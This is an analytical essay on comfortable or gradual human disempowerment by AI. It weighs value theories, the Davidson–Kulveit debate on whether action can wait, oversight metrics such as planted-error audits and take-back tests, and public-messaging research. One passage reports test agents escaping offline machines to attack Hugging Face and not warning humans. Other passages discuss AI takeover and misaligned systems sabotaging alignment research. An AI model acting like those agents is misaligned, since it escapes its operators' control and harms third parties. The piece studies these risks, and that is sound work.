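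Status quo bias would affect judgements about AI in both directions. People today may resist handing over control partly because they are used to having it, and people born after a handover may resist taking it back because they are used to living without it. Neither group's preference would be strong evidence about which life is better.

The experience machine is also an imperfect comparison, because people who lost influence to AI but remained comfortable would still live in the real world. Contact with the world seems to matter to people. The *Encyclopedia* reports an experiment by Hindriks and Douven in which 29% of participants accepted an experience machine, but 53% accepted a pill that brought similar pleasure without cutting them off from the world.

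Nozick briefly mentions a closer comparison, a "result machine" that produces in the world any result a person would have produced. Under good AI government, diseases might similarly disappear and sensible laws might pass as people would have wished, without their doing anything. None of these experiments tested that case. Nozick objected that such machines live people's lives for them. The objection covers only part of life here, since people without influence over institutions could still raise children, write songs and argue with their neighbours. It applies more fully if people are deceived about their influence, like the investors in Christiano's story whose advisers persuade them that their money is changing the world.

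### Comfort for whom?

People can live comfortably in a civilisation that wastes most of its future. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe. In such a world, civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form with little or no value. According to the EA Forum entry on dystopias, Ord distinguishes undesired dystopias, which nobody living in them wants, from enforced dystopias, which some people want, and desired dystopias, which most people want. Comfortable disempowerment could begin as the undesired kind, because competition drives each firm and state towards it, and could become the desired kind as people adapted.

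But it isn't obvious that a society of healthy, happy people has little or no value. It counts as a dystopia only if we add a premise about what else the civilisation could have achieved. In the earlier numerical example, people direct 5% of a much larger economy. If AI systems spend the other 95% on nothing worthwhile, most of the potential that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing is gone, even though people are richer than before.

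Davidson, trying to make the best case for a view he doubts, imagines AI systems that give their owners a little of what they want and divert more than 99% of the resources to worthless ends. Because nobody is going to die, the people in charge have only weak selfish reasons to stop this, and they adopt ideologies that deny anything is being lost. He finds the story coherent but unlikely.

Even a hedonist could think a comfortable loss of influence would be enormously bad if she cares about all the wellbeing the future could contain. 80,000 Hours warns in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI systems with no conscious experience might replace people. A universe full of such systems would contain no pleasure, however productive it was. If the systems were conscious and happy, though, she might welcome them.

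### Whether the comfort would last

Someone who cares only about human comfort still has a reason to care who controls it, because institutions that no longer need people could stop providing it.

Davidson expects people to live on income from capital, or from taxes on AI, after their wages disappear. Kulveit replies that both depend on the state, which has to enforce property rights and pay out the money. He also doubts that collecting income in people's name would give them control over it. Britain's tax authority, for example, is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it.

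Davidson answers that property already depends entirely on the state. That is true, but the state now also depends on people's work, and after full automation it would not. Davidson also suggests that the state could tax AI and give everyone money that they must invest, letting them spend only the returns. Incomes would then not depend on a yearly political decision, though a later government could still abolish the scheme.

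Keeping people comfortable could come to cost a very small share of output. In the earlier example, people direct 250 units out of an economy of 5,000. If the economy grew another 50-fold, the same 250 units would be 0.1% of output, so even slight goodwill towards people might be enough. The generosity of the Gulf monarchies is some evidence for this, but their rulers still have reason to fear a revolt, and an automated army might remove that fear.

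Even a small annual risk adds up. Suppose the institutions have an invented 1% chance each year of permanently ceasing to provide for people. The comfort then has a 37% chance of lasting a century (0.99 to the power of 100) and lasts about 100 years on average. If people keep enough influence to reverse nine in ten such failures, the annual chance of permanent failure falls to 0.1%, the chance of lasting a century rises to 90%, and the average duration rises to about 1,000 years. Even a hedonist, who puts no value on influence for its own sake, would therefore want people to keep it as insurance.

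Human control can fail too. If people governing themselves had a 2% chance of ruin each year, perhaps through war, a hedonist should prefer AI government with a 1% annual chance of ruin, even if people could never take back control. The risk that comfort under AI might not last is therefore a reason to keep some means of correcting AI, but not a sufficient reason to refuse its help.

### Choosing a handover or drifting into one

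A country could decide after a long public debate to let AI run its tax system, with a review every ten years. It could also become just as dependent on AI because each department copied the next. Citizens might get identical refunds in both cases. 80,000 Hours accepts that humanity might one day willingly leave the future to AI systems it considers worthy descendants, but worries about an unintentional handover that few people would endorse.

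People choose to hand over influence only if they know what they are giving up and have a realistic alternative. A family that buys an AI assistant has hardly agreed to what happens when every family, firm and ministry does the same. Competition also removes alternatives, since a firm that must automate or close has little choice.

A loss of influence is reversible only if people can undo it in practice. Rost argues that identifiable human institutions must have the power to override or dissolve an AI authority, and must be able to use that power with the abilities they have. A parliament with the legal right to switch off the health service's AI would fail this test if nobody could run the hospitals without it.

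Pettit told Mounk that a contract someone signed years ago does not justify a relationship in which the other side holds dominating power over her. People born after a handover to AI would not have consented even at the outset.

Letting people take back influence from AI is risky, because a reckless majority could use that ability to stop an AI from preventing an atrocity, and a small faction could use it to seize power. Countries face a milder version of this problem with independent central banks. They usually let the legislature change the bank's mandate but not set interest rates.

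The table compares how four views of what matters would judge three outcomes.

| What matters | People choose it and can reverse it | Nobody chose it or can reverse it, but comfort lasts | Nobody can reverse it, and comfort ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comfort | Good if AI governs better | Little or no loss | Disaster |
| All wellbeing the future could contain | Good if AI governs better | Anything from a gain to an enormous loss, depending on what AI does with its share | Disaster, unless AI systems flourish |
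| Living one's own life | Some loss, perhaps worth accepting | A larger loss that nobody can repair | Disaster |
| Freedom from domination | Acceptable while people can contest and revoke it | Serious loss if some agent holds the power | Disaster |

The views disagree most about the middle column. Someone who says that comfortable disempowerment would not be bad at all has to believe both that the comfort would last and that only comfort matters. The first column is less controversial, because all four views can accept a handover that works well and that people can undo in practice. All four also give people reason to keep the handover reversible while they are unsure how AI will behave, though the drawbacks of doing so could outweigh the benefits once they have strong evidence that the AI is trustworthy.

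A funder who can't decide between the theories can still make a rough estimate. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that lasting comfort would lose nothing and a 40% chance that it would lose a quarter of the future's value. Her expected loss is 10% of that value. If she also sees a 20% chance that comfort ends and all of the future's value is lost, the total rises to 28% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), of which 20 points come from the chance that comfort ends.

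These numbers are also invented, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can compare losses across theories this way. But with numbers like these, she would learn more from studying how long institutions keep serving people they no longer need than from trying to settle what makes life worth living.

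## Judging whether action can wait

Someone who believes a comfortable loss of influence would be a disaster can still be right to put off preventing it if governments could do so just as well in 2040 as in 2027. Tom Davidson, who also works on AI-assisted coups, makes the case for waiting in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.

### The case for waiting

Davidson argues that it may be too late to stop an AI takeover or a coup once it is plainly under way, and that whoever is behind it will fight back, so people have to prepare in advance. A gradual loss of influence would unfold over years, so people could study it as it happened and understand it far better than anyone does today. They could also use AI much more capable than today's against it, because the AI systems in this scenario are usually only mildly misaligned and don't sabotage the people they work for. If people struggled to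 meet their basic needs, nearly everyone would have a very strong reason to act.

Davidson adds that mild misalignment may not last. Companies could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, throughout the years that disempowerment takes. If those systems were good enough to make progress, each generation would be better aligned and would do better work on aligning the next. If they made no progress, they might be sabotaging the research, which is the ordinary takeover problem. They might also not care about helping, but he thinks people would probably notice that. A co-author of the original paper replied below the post that a solution might exist but make AI perform much worse. Competition would then keep companies from adopting it, and misalignment would persist even after researchers had found a way to fix it.

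Davidson estimates that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a misalignment catastrophe. The estimate is an informed hunch, made after a couple of days on the subject, and he calls his notes very rough.

The figure also leaves out gradual disempowerment that ends with a few owners and officials in charge. Davidson considers this a real risk, and it could happen without anyone plotting it. If extreme concentration of power had a 10% chance, and slow drift accounted for half of that (both numbers are invented), Davidson's ratio would put the chance that everyone loses power at 1%. But a nurse with no shares in an AI company would have a 6% chance of losing her influence gradually, because she would lose it both in that 1% and in the 5% where slow drift leaves a few people in charge.

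Part of the dispute is about what "solved alignment" means. Kulveit takes it to mean that AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without egregious mistakes. He thinks people could still lose their influence to such systems. Even using that definition, Davidson disagrees, provided the AI handles the conflicts about as well as a fairly competent person would, so the two also differ about how institutions behave.

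*Thomas Larsen's Shortform* makes the related complaint that "gradual disempowerment" lumps together several threats, some implausible, whose solutions have little in common. If Larsen is right, whether action can wait may depend on the threat. A country might safely postpone deciding who owns AI companies' shares but not who commands an automated police force.

### Whether people could still act

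Davidson's argument holds only if people keep the ability to respond while they study the problem. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that this ability is among the things people would lose. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, whose work AI could take over. Protests work partly because police officers may refuse to break them up, but a government with AI surveillance and automated police could stop protests before they started.

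Repairs can also reduce people's leverage to secure later ones. An income funded by taxes on AI would replace lost wages, but it would leave people with less leverage over the state, which they would have to rely on for the next repair.

Davidson replies that a rescue wouldn't need mass protest. A few countries and companies lead in AI, only dozens of people run them, and truthful AI advisers could warn those people and help them reach an agreement. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that such advice is the biggest reason for hope. But he pointed out that people often fail to prevent things they can all see coming, such as a world war or a company's slide into bureaucracy. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have AI that was really good at organising opposition to the government.

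A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says the crux is whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter together. If neighbouring states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a settlement that humans could not. They might also compete to make the first irrevocable threat, or the state with the weaker diplomat might refuse any deal too complicated for it to trust. Nobody has good evidence on this yet, so it is a mistake to treat help from future AI as certain or worthless.

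People have less motive to act if they expect to stay comfortable. Davidson's claim that everyone would have strong reasons to respond applies to absolute disempowerment. In his best case for the opposing view, he grants that the people in charge would have only weak selfish reasons to stop the loss. Hundreds of them, at about 20 leading AI companies and in several rival blocs of countries, would also have to agree. In the comments on the post, he also accepts that AI advisers are more likely to fail to warn people about a much worse future than about everyone's death. His reasons for waiting are therefore weakest when disempowerment is comfortable.

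Some leaders could even favour the handover out of self-interest. One of the paper's authors suggests that a leader might accept a deal in which he stays rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI can do as it pleases with what he controls. Each leader who takes the deal puts pressure on the others, because anyone who wants power later has to stay competitive now.

When change is slow and comfortable, there is also no date on which waiting becomes an obvious mistake. Each additional year of delay does little harm and the benefits of AI are immediate, so a series of reasonable postponements can use up all the time available to act. Duvenaud compares people to a turkey that takes each day's feed as further evidence that the farmer means well.

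Public distrust of AI makes some reaction to comfortable disempowerment likely, but the reaction could easily come late or miss its target. Polls show that most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want safety standards. This distrust would help any politician who wanted to slow the handover of decisions to AI, and some people expect it to make the public react in time. People may be slow to worry about dangers they have to infer, but governments can respond massively once a danger is visible, as the United States did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Comfortable disempowerment involves no such attack, however, and a government could calm angry voters by restricting chatbots and facial recognition while its ministries kept handing over decisions.

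### Kings who kept their palaces

Davidson finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies could lose their power, since they would notice it happening. Kulveit answered partly with the example of the British king, who doesn't control the taxes that officials collect in his name. The royal family still lives in palaces, and people could similarly live very well in an automated society that they rule only in name.

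A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed. James II also defied Parliament and was deposed, American colonists rebelled against British rule, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. British monarchs gave up most of their remaining power peacefully, but by then they knew that kings who resisted could be overthrown or killed. In the commenter's view, the AI equivalent would be a violent takeover of some countries followed by the peaceful surrender of others, which is much closer to a sudden takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

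The objection is right about the history, so the monarchy is a poor model of painless decline. But the objection gives little reason to wait, because humanity is in the kings' position, and noticing a loss of power is not enough to stop it. Charles I and James II knew what they were losing and resisted, but they lost because their opponents were stronger.

A power can also lapse peacefully because nobody uses it, and its holder may not find out until they try to use it. The last British monarch to refuse assent to a bill passed by Parliament was Queen Anne, in 1708. No law has abolished the power since, but a monarch who used it against Parliament today would cause a constitutional crisis.

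The same commenter mentions another, more encouraging cause. Writers such as Voltaire sometimes persuaded kings and aristocrats to give up power they could have kept, and AI systems that produced most of the culture might persuade people in the same way. But Voltaire was far wittier than the aristocracy's defenders, whereas AI could make the case for human control almost as entertaining as the case against it, even if supporters of human control paid for only 1% of the content. If so, people might still be able to persuade one another long after they had lost the ability to strike.

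### A race between influence and coordination

Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, meaning a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, whether or not people are dead. Wiblin asked him to divide the risk between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but he gave one figure for both, so it doesn't show how likely he thinks people are to lose influence without suffering.

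The figure also depends heavily on his values. He expects competition to replace people with beings that care about little besides growth. If he thought a future full of thriving, competing beings was good in itself, he would put the probability of doom at only 5–10%. A reader who shares his predictions but not his values could therefore be far less worried.

A high probability of disaster doesn't by itself make the problem urgent, but Duvenaud argues separately for acting early. He says that people now have a lot of influence but coordinate badly, and that coordination will improve while their influence declines. The outcome depends on whether people can help set up strong global coordination before they lose the influence to do so. He wants better forecasting and better collective decision-making before it becomes obvious to investors and officials that people no longer contribute much.

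Davidson expects the tools for solving the problem to improve with time. In reply, Duvenaud agrees that they will, but doubts that people will still be the ones using them.

### When waiting wins

Both sides could be reasonable, depending on how likely people are to still be able to act later. Suppose, for illustration, that acting now would cut the risk by 20%, while acting later, with more knowledge and better AI, would cut it by 50% if people can still act by then. If the chance of that is 60%, waiting cuts the risk by 30% on average (0.5 × 0.6), which is better than acting now. If the chance is 30%, waiting cuts the risk by only 15%. Waiting is better only if the chance is above 40% (0.2 ÷ 0.5).

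Waiting is justified only if the chance of still being able to act later is high enough, and that threshold depends on how much better later action would be. If later action would cut the risk by 25% instead of 50%, the chance would need to be 80%. Davidson's optimism about future AI lowers the threshold, while Kulveit's pessimism about institutions makes it less likely to be met. Neither estimates the chance of still being able to act.

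How fast institutions lose their abilities gives a rough estimate of the chance that people can still act later. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) presents a model in which institutional capacity erodes by 8% a year, an assumption based partly on research in which organisations lost 5–15% of their knowledge during outsourcing. If much better AI tools arrive in five years and governments need another five to put them to use, 43% of that capacity would be left (0.92 to the power of 10). Treating that share as the chance that people can still act is crude, but it makes waiting narrowly the better choice. The model also allows for erosion of 3% to 15% a year, which gives chances from 74% down to 20%. Whether waiting is better therefore depends mostly on the erosion rate, which nobody has measured for AI.

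Forecasts of AI progress changed a lot in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

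The big change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They count AI as reaching this level roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

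Faster progress favours waiting because it brings better tools sooner, but it may also speed up the loss of influence, which is a reason to act now. The table continues the illustrative example, on the assumption that governments still need five years to put new tools to use.

| | Years until later action takes effect | Chance that people can still act | Average cut in risk from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
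| Original pace | 10 | 43% | 22% |
| AI progress doubles, erosion stays the same | 7.5 | 54% | 27% |
| AI progress and erosion both double | 7.5 | 29% | 14% |

Acting now cuts the risk by 20% in every row. If governments also became twice as fast, everything would happen in half the time and the chance would return to 43%. The case for waiting therefore weakens most if AI and the loss of influence speed up but parliaments and courts don't. That seems fairly likely, because a firm can hand a decision to a new model in an afternoon, while laws take years. But large institutions may also be slow to adopt AI, which would delay the loss of influence.

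A government that plans to wait also should not rely on knowing how many years it has, because even specialists can be badly surprised within three months. In August, even the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November, yet 1.7 was the factor Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's estimate.

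People can act both now and later, though the calculation so far has treated these as alternatives. If a 20% cut now and a possible 50% cut later combine, the total at the original pace is about 37%. Early action can also aim to keep later action possible. In this example, each ten percentage points added to p increase the expected cut in risk from waiting by five points, even if nothing else about the problem changes.

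### What responsible waiting requires

People can learn from a slow problem only if somebody measures it. A government that decides to wait should therefore agree in advance on measurable thresholds, and state and prepare the action it will take if each one is crossed. It should also make someone responsible for checking each measure, because otherwise the problem can worsen for years without anyone acting.

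The United Kingdom has such an arrangement for inflation. If inflation moves more than one percentage point away from the 2% target, the governor of the Bank of England has to write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why it did and what the bank will do about it. A letter is a mild response, but it means officials can't quietly dismiss the figure.

Thresholds for human influence are much harder to set. Kulveit and colleagues list the search for tipping points among their research priorities, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle losses of control may escape notice until people have ceded authority. The point of no return probably comes well before the worst outcome, so a useful threshold would have to trigger a response early. False alarms would be tolerable if that first response were modest, such as a public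 review or a pause in further automation.

**Labour's share of income** has the longest record. In the United States it has stayed around 60% of GDP for over a century, so a sustained fall to 50% would stand out even to people who had forgotten what was normal. But it measures how people earn money, which is only loosely related to what they control. It could fall because companies gained market power, or stay high because people were paid well to approve whatever AI recommended. It would also probably fall only after firms had reorganised around AI.

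The share of GDP that goes to humans is a wider measure with a different weakness. Duvenaud expects the measures people care about most to become targets in fights over welfare. If the law guaranteed humans 10% of GDP, for example, human-AI hybrids might claim to count as human, and the official share could look adequate while ordinary people received little. Other statistics are ambiguous from the start. He once suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases because a sharp fall might mean people had withdrawn into virtual reality, but it might equally mean medicine had improved. Some of his co-authors have been working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, a set of concrete questions to which experts and forecasters could assign probabilities.

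**Decisions made without human review** are a closer measure of influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. A regulator could collect these figures from large companies, but it would have to weight the decisions by importance, because people don't need to review every choice a spam filter makes.

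But a company can improve its score by paying someone to click "approve". *The Institutional Window* (2026), a study of how firms could keep people able to take over from AI, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which medical readers rated mammograms with an AI's suggestion in view. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. A human reviewed every image, so an auditor would learn more by planting known errors among the AI's recommendations and counting how many the reviewers caught.

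Companies could also report trends in how people use their assistants. *Who's in Charge?* found that signs of someone having adopted a false belief became markedly more common from June 2025 in conversations that users had rated. This shows regular monitoring is feasible. But the rise could reflect a change in which users leave ratings, and the figures concern people's private judgement more than their power over institutions. The companies that hold the data would also be reporting on their own products.

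**Take-back tests** check whether people can resume a task they have delegated to AI. A benefits office might switch off its AI for a month, or send a random sample of claims to staff working without it, and see whether staff decide claims well enough and on time. The result is close to a yes or a no, and people notice trends more readily in results of that kind. The tests also check an ability that officials might wrongly take for granted. *AI Debris* (2026) points out that organisations often assume skills will return when they remove an AI system, but by then the experienced staff and their unwritten knowledge may have gone.

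Before the handover, the office should record how well its staff do the job. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) notes that a person's performance without AI can in principle be observed when the AI arrives, but declines with disuse. If testers compared each year's staff only with the previous year's, the baseline would shift every year and a gradual decline could go unnoticed.

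Keeping people able to pass can be expensive. In the model in *The Institutional Window*, people maintain their skill only if they handle at least this share of cases themselves:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the share of cases in which the AI fails, φ is how quickly people learn from working on cases, and γ is how quickly they forget. If φ is ten times γ (an invented ratio) and the AI fails in 10% of cases, people have to handle half of all cases to stay competent. If it fails in 1%, they have to handle 91%. The share rises because better AI gives people fewer failures to learn from. For radiology, the study's own estimate is that people have to handle more than nine in ten scans.

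A hospital that followed that rule would give up most of the benefit of its AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends deliberately assigning some tasks to people to maintain their skills, and describes the resulting inefficiencies as minor. That may be true of mediocre AI but not of very good AI. Governments therefore can't keep every task recoverable, but they could concentrate on the tasks that let people correct everything else, such as counting votes, auditing AI systems, hearing appeals and commanding the police.

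Even if every ministry passed a test of taking tasks back from AI by borrowing staff from the others, all of them might fail if they had to switch off their AI in the same week. A ministry may also be able to take back a task while voters have no way to make it do so. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a single rating of human influence does not show who holds that influence or which decisions people can still contest.

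The next table gives an example of a complete arrangement. The thresholds are invented, and a legislature would have to argue about them.

| Warning sign | Threshold | Owner | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Falls by five percentage points within five years | Finance ministry | Hold a vote on a drafted law that spreads ownership of capital |
| Human review of important decisions | Reviewers miss more than a quarter of planted errors | National auditor | Send the most serious cases to people working without AI |
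| Take-back test | A vital service can't run acceptably for a month without its AI | A committee of the legislature | Stop further delegation in that service and rebuild its staff |

Kulveit and colleagues consider limits on AI a stopgap. They expect limits to sacrifice some of AI's value, and the more value a limit sacrifices, the harder firms will try to get round it. Countries that enforce limits may also fall behind countries that don't. A legislature could reduce these problems by passing limits into law before they cause any losses, and by choosing limits the country can sustain even if other countries do nothing.

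If AI progress in 2027 is anything like the November forecasts, a five-year trend in labour's share would come far too late to help decide whether action can wait. Auditors can plant errors every month, and a benefits office can test a sample of claims every quarter, so these two signs would still be useful if time turned out to be short.

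## Choosing how to describe the risk to the public

Legislatures are unlikely to adopt warning signs for human influence, let alone act on them, unless voters push them to. An advocate who wants that pressure has to decide what to tell people, and a comfortable loss of influence is an awkward thing to campaign against. She has at least five options:

- warn that AI could suddenly kill everyone;
- name the comfortable loss of influence directly;
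- talk about present harms, such as lost jobs and harm to children;
- ask who will be in charge;
- start with present harms and move on to future ones.

No published study appears to compare all five, so she has to piece the comparison together from tests of some of them.

### Jobs and children first, extinction last

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to do something about AI, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

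The study used maximum difference scaling, which prevents people from calling every message very persuasive, as they can in an ordinary poll. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the participant picked the most compelling and the least compelling. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times. In the simplest form of scoring, a message gains a point each time someone picks it as most compelling and loses a point each time someone picks it as least compelling, so a score of zero means that people made both choices equally often.

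| Theme | Result | Who responded relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest groups |
| Inequality | Low | People aged 25–34 |
| Mental health | Low, largely because of one message | People aged 35–44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | People aged 18–24, who ranked it fourth of six |

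Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups. The paper's abstract claims that it did worst in every group, which is a slight overstatement, as the last row shows.

These scores are purely relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had been persuasive. Three messages are also a small sample of what an advocate could say about a theme. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, was so unpopular that the theme's average rises to zero without it. Better-written warnings about extinction might also have scored higher.

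The participants also only said what would move them and did not have to act on it. In the accompanying focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme could therefore make many people anxious without leading them to demand anything from their government.

The authors have a stake in the result. The Seismic Foundation exists to mobilise the public on AI risk, and its co-authors came from the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They argue at length for talking about present harms, then present the test as confirmation. But they also worry about catastrophic risk, so they would presumably have been glad to learn that people respond to warnings about it. A group that doesn't campaign on AI risk should repeat the test, but there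 is no particular reason to think its ranking is wrong.

None of the six themes was a comfortable loss of influence to AI, and how well that theme would have done depends on why extinction did badly. One of the paper's explanations is that people avoid thinking about their own death. If that is the main reason, a comfortable loss of influence might do better, because nobody dies in it. Another explanation is that people engage with dangers they can relate to their own lives. The authors think the 1983 television film *The Day After* could move audiences on nuclear war partly because so many viewers remembered bombed cities. Nobody remembers a society that lost its influence to AI, so on this explanation the theme would do as badly as extinction, or worse. The authors say they inferred both explanations from research on other subjects.

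One argument for extinction warnings is that they don't make individuals less worried about present harms, as Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this leaves open how the warnings affect funding and regulators' attention. That matters because a legislature persuaded by the danger of extinction can write a law, as California did, that doesn't require developers to consider people's influence at all.

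### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on computers that should have had no internet access. About 1,200 of the agents contacted one another, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face's computers. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that retells the story for the public, counts at least 20 transcripts in which an agent asked whether it should take part in the attack or in other cheating. Three agents considered warning a human, but none did.

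The research firm Engagious was halfway through testing messages about AI risk when the full extent of the break-in became known. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences work.

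The July script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The risk had sounded like conjecture in July, but it now seemed plausible to them, and they began to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

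The script followed an order that Engagious recommends. It began with current problems such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then presented the break-in as an emerging problem, moved on to future catastrophes, and ended with proposals for regulation. Using this order is the fifth of the advocate's options, and the focus groups are the best evidence for it.

The focus groups are not strong evidence. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or who paid for the research. The August script also differed from the July one in other ways, such as including an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the break-in may not fully explain the better response. And people in a focus group hear the whole story, which few voters will.

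Outside the focus groups, the break-in's effect is hard to find. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, wrote in September that the break-in and a resignation at Anthropic had captured public attention. But in a Quinnipiac University poll that month, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last of 13 issues. Neither poll is a proper test of the break-in's effect, because a break-in at a technology company hardly alters anyone's daily life, and an event can change what people believe about AI without making them rank it above healthcare. A pollster could test the effect by describing the break-in to a random half of a sample, but nobody seems to have published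 such a poll.

Advocates who use the story also have to decide how to tell it. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had not restricted its agents properly, that the agents simply followed a logical path to an outside server, and that panicked commentators repeated a story that makes the industry's products look powerful. The first two points don't make the event harmless, because software that follows a logical path into another company's computers is a problem whatever its motives. But Higgins is right that exaggeration is risky. "700 agents broke into another company during a test" is alarming enough, and an advocate who says the agents longed to be free will look foolish when somebody reads the transcripts.

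The break-in is a poor illustration of comfortable disempowerment because it was sudden, had identifiable culprits and a victim, and involved agents acting against their operators' instructions. The remedies Engagious tested suit that kind of danger: government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch", stronger export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass their own AI laws, and more say for citizens over data centres. Only the last directly gives ordinary people more influence. A kill switch protects that influence only if the country could manage after someone had used the switch.

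Participants in the July groups supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So advocates may be able to get people to agree with such policies without convincing them that disaster is likely, but getting them to care enough to vote on the issue is harder.

Engagious also found that "AI is making people dumber" was not very compelling, because AI users didn't think it was making them dumber, though they readily believed it of children. This is a problem for anyone making one of the main arguments about gradual disempowerment, that people lose skills they stop using. An advocate could avoid accusing her listeners by talking about institutions, such as a tax office whose staff have forgotten how to assess a return. "AI is dehumanizing" did much better, particularly among liberals. But the phrase can cover almost anything a person dislikes about AI, so its success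 doesn't show what people would want done.

### Saying it outright

The dependency warning in the British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of naming the loss directly. After reading it, 82% of participants scored above the midpoint on the loss-of-control scale, compared with 45% of those who had read about human officials.

In a preliminary test with 301 people, participants agreed much more strongly after reading the dependency text that their government could no longer function effectively without AI, by almost 0.9 standard deviations. A single paragraph about a familiar office, without the word "disempowerment", was evidently enough to get the point across. But the experiment measured what people felt just after reading, not whether they cared more about this than about the cost of housing.

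People might also object to a comfortable future because nobody in it needs them. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a survey in which the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work. Even among younger people and nonvoters, the groups most attracted to the idea, fewer than 30% thought being free to pursue their interests would be a good thing. Many said jobs provide dignity and purpose. Advocates could build on this, but they would need some care, because missing a job is different from missing power over the government.

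Asking who will be in charge is a simpler way to raise the subject of influence. It also gives people someone to blame, which comfortable disempowerment otherwise does not. In the poll that Gold reports, Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who have none. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, some of the most politically active participants already saw AI as part of a wider loss of control.

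The poll needs some discounting. It was commissioned by an organisation launched by Alex Bores, who had made AI safety a theme of his unsuccessful run for Congress. Few people would side with billionaires against the public in any poll. AI also came last of 13 issues in the same poll.

A deeper problem is that the message fits only the version of gradual disempowerment in which a few owners keep control, not the version in which nobody does. Even if voters replaced the head of every AI company with an elected official, competition would still push ministries and firms to hand decisions to AI. An advocate could cover both versions by also asking whether the people in charge could still take those decisions back.

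### Winning the wrong remedy

The main danger of campaigning on present harms is that the government fixes those harms and people go on losing influence. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) includes a script for a political advertisement that proposes an "American Stability Plan". The plan would give anyone who loses a job to AI a new one, protect their income up to $250,000, and guarantee their family's healthcare. They would also keep their home as long as they were willing to work. The plan would prevent a great deal of misery, but it would also make disempowerment comfortable, because nothing in it gives people any more influence.

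The ability to strike gives workers little influence if the state employs them in guaranteed jobs that AI could do better. If they strike, the state loses nothing and saves their wages.

American voters like jobs programmes. When Blue Rose Research asked in March 2026 how the government should protect people from losing work to AI, 54% chose creating good jobs and 17% chose giving people money directly. *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), by CSAIP, an organisation that develops policies for sharing the gains from AI, compares 79 economic policies. Respondents read short arguments for and against a policy before giving a final view, and more people supported than opposed 61 of the 79. Policies on training and the labour market were significantly more popular than those in the other three categories (taxation, income support, and ownership and governance).

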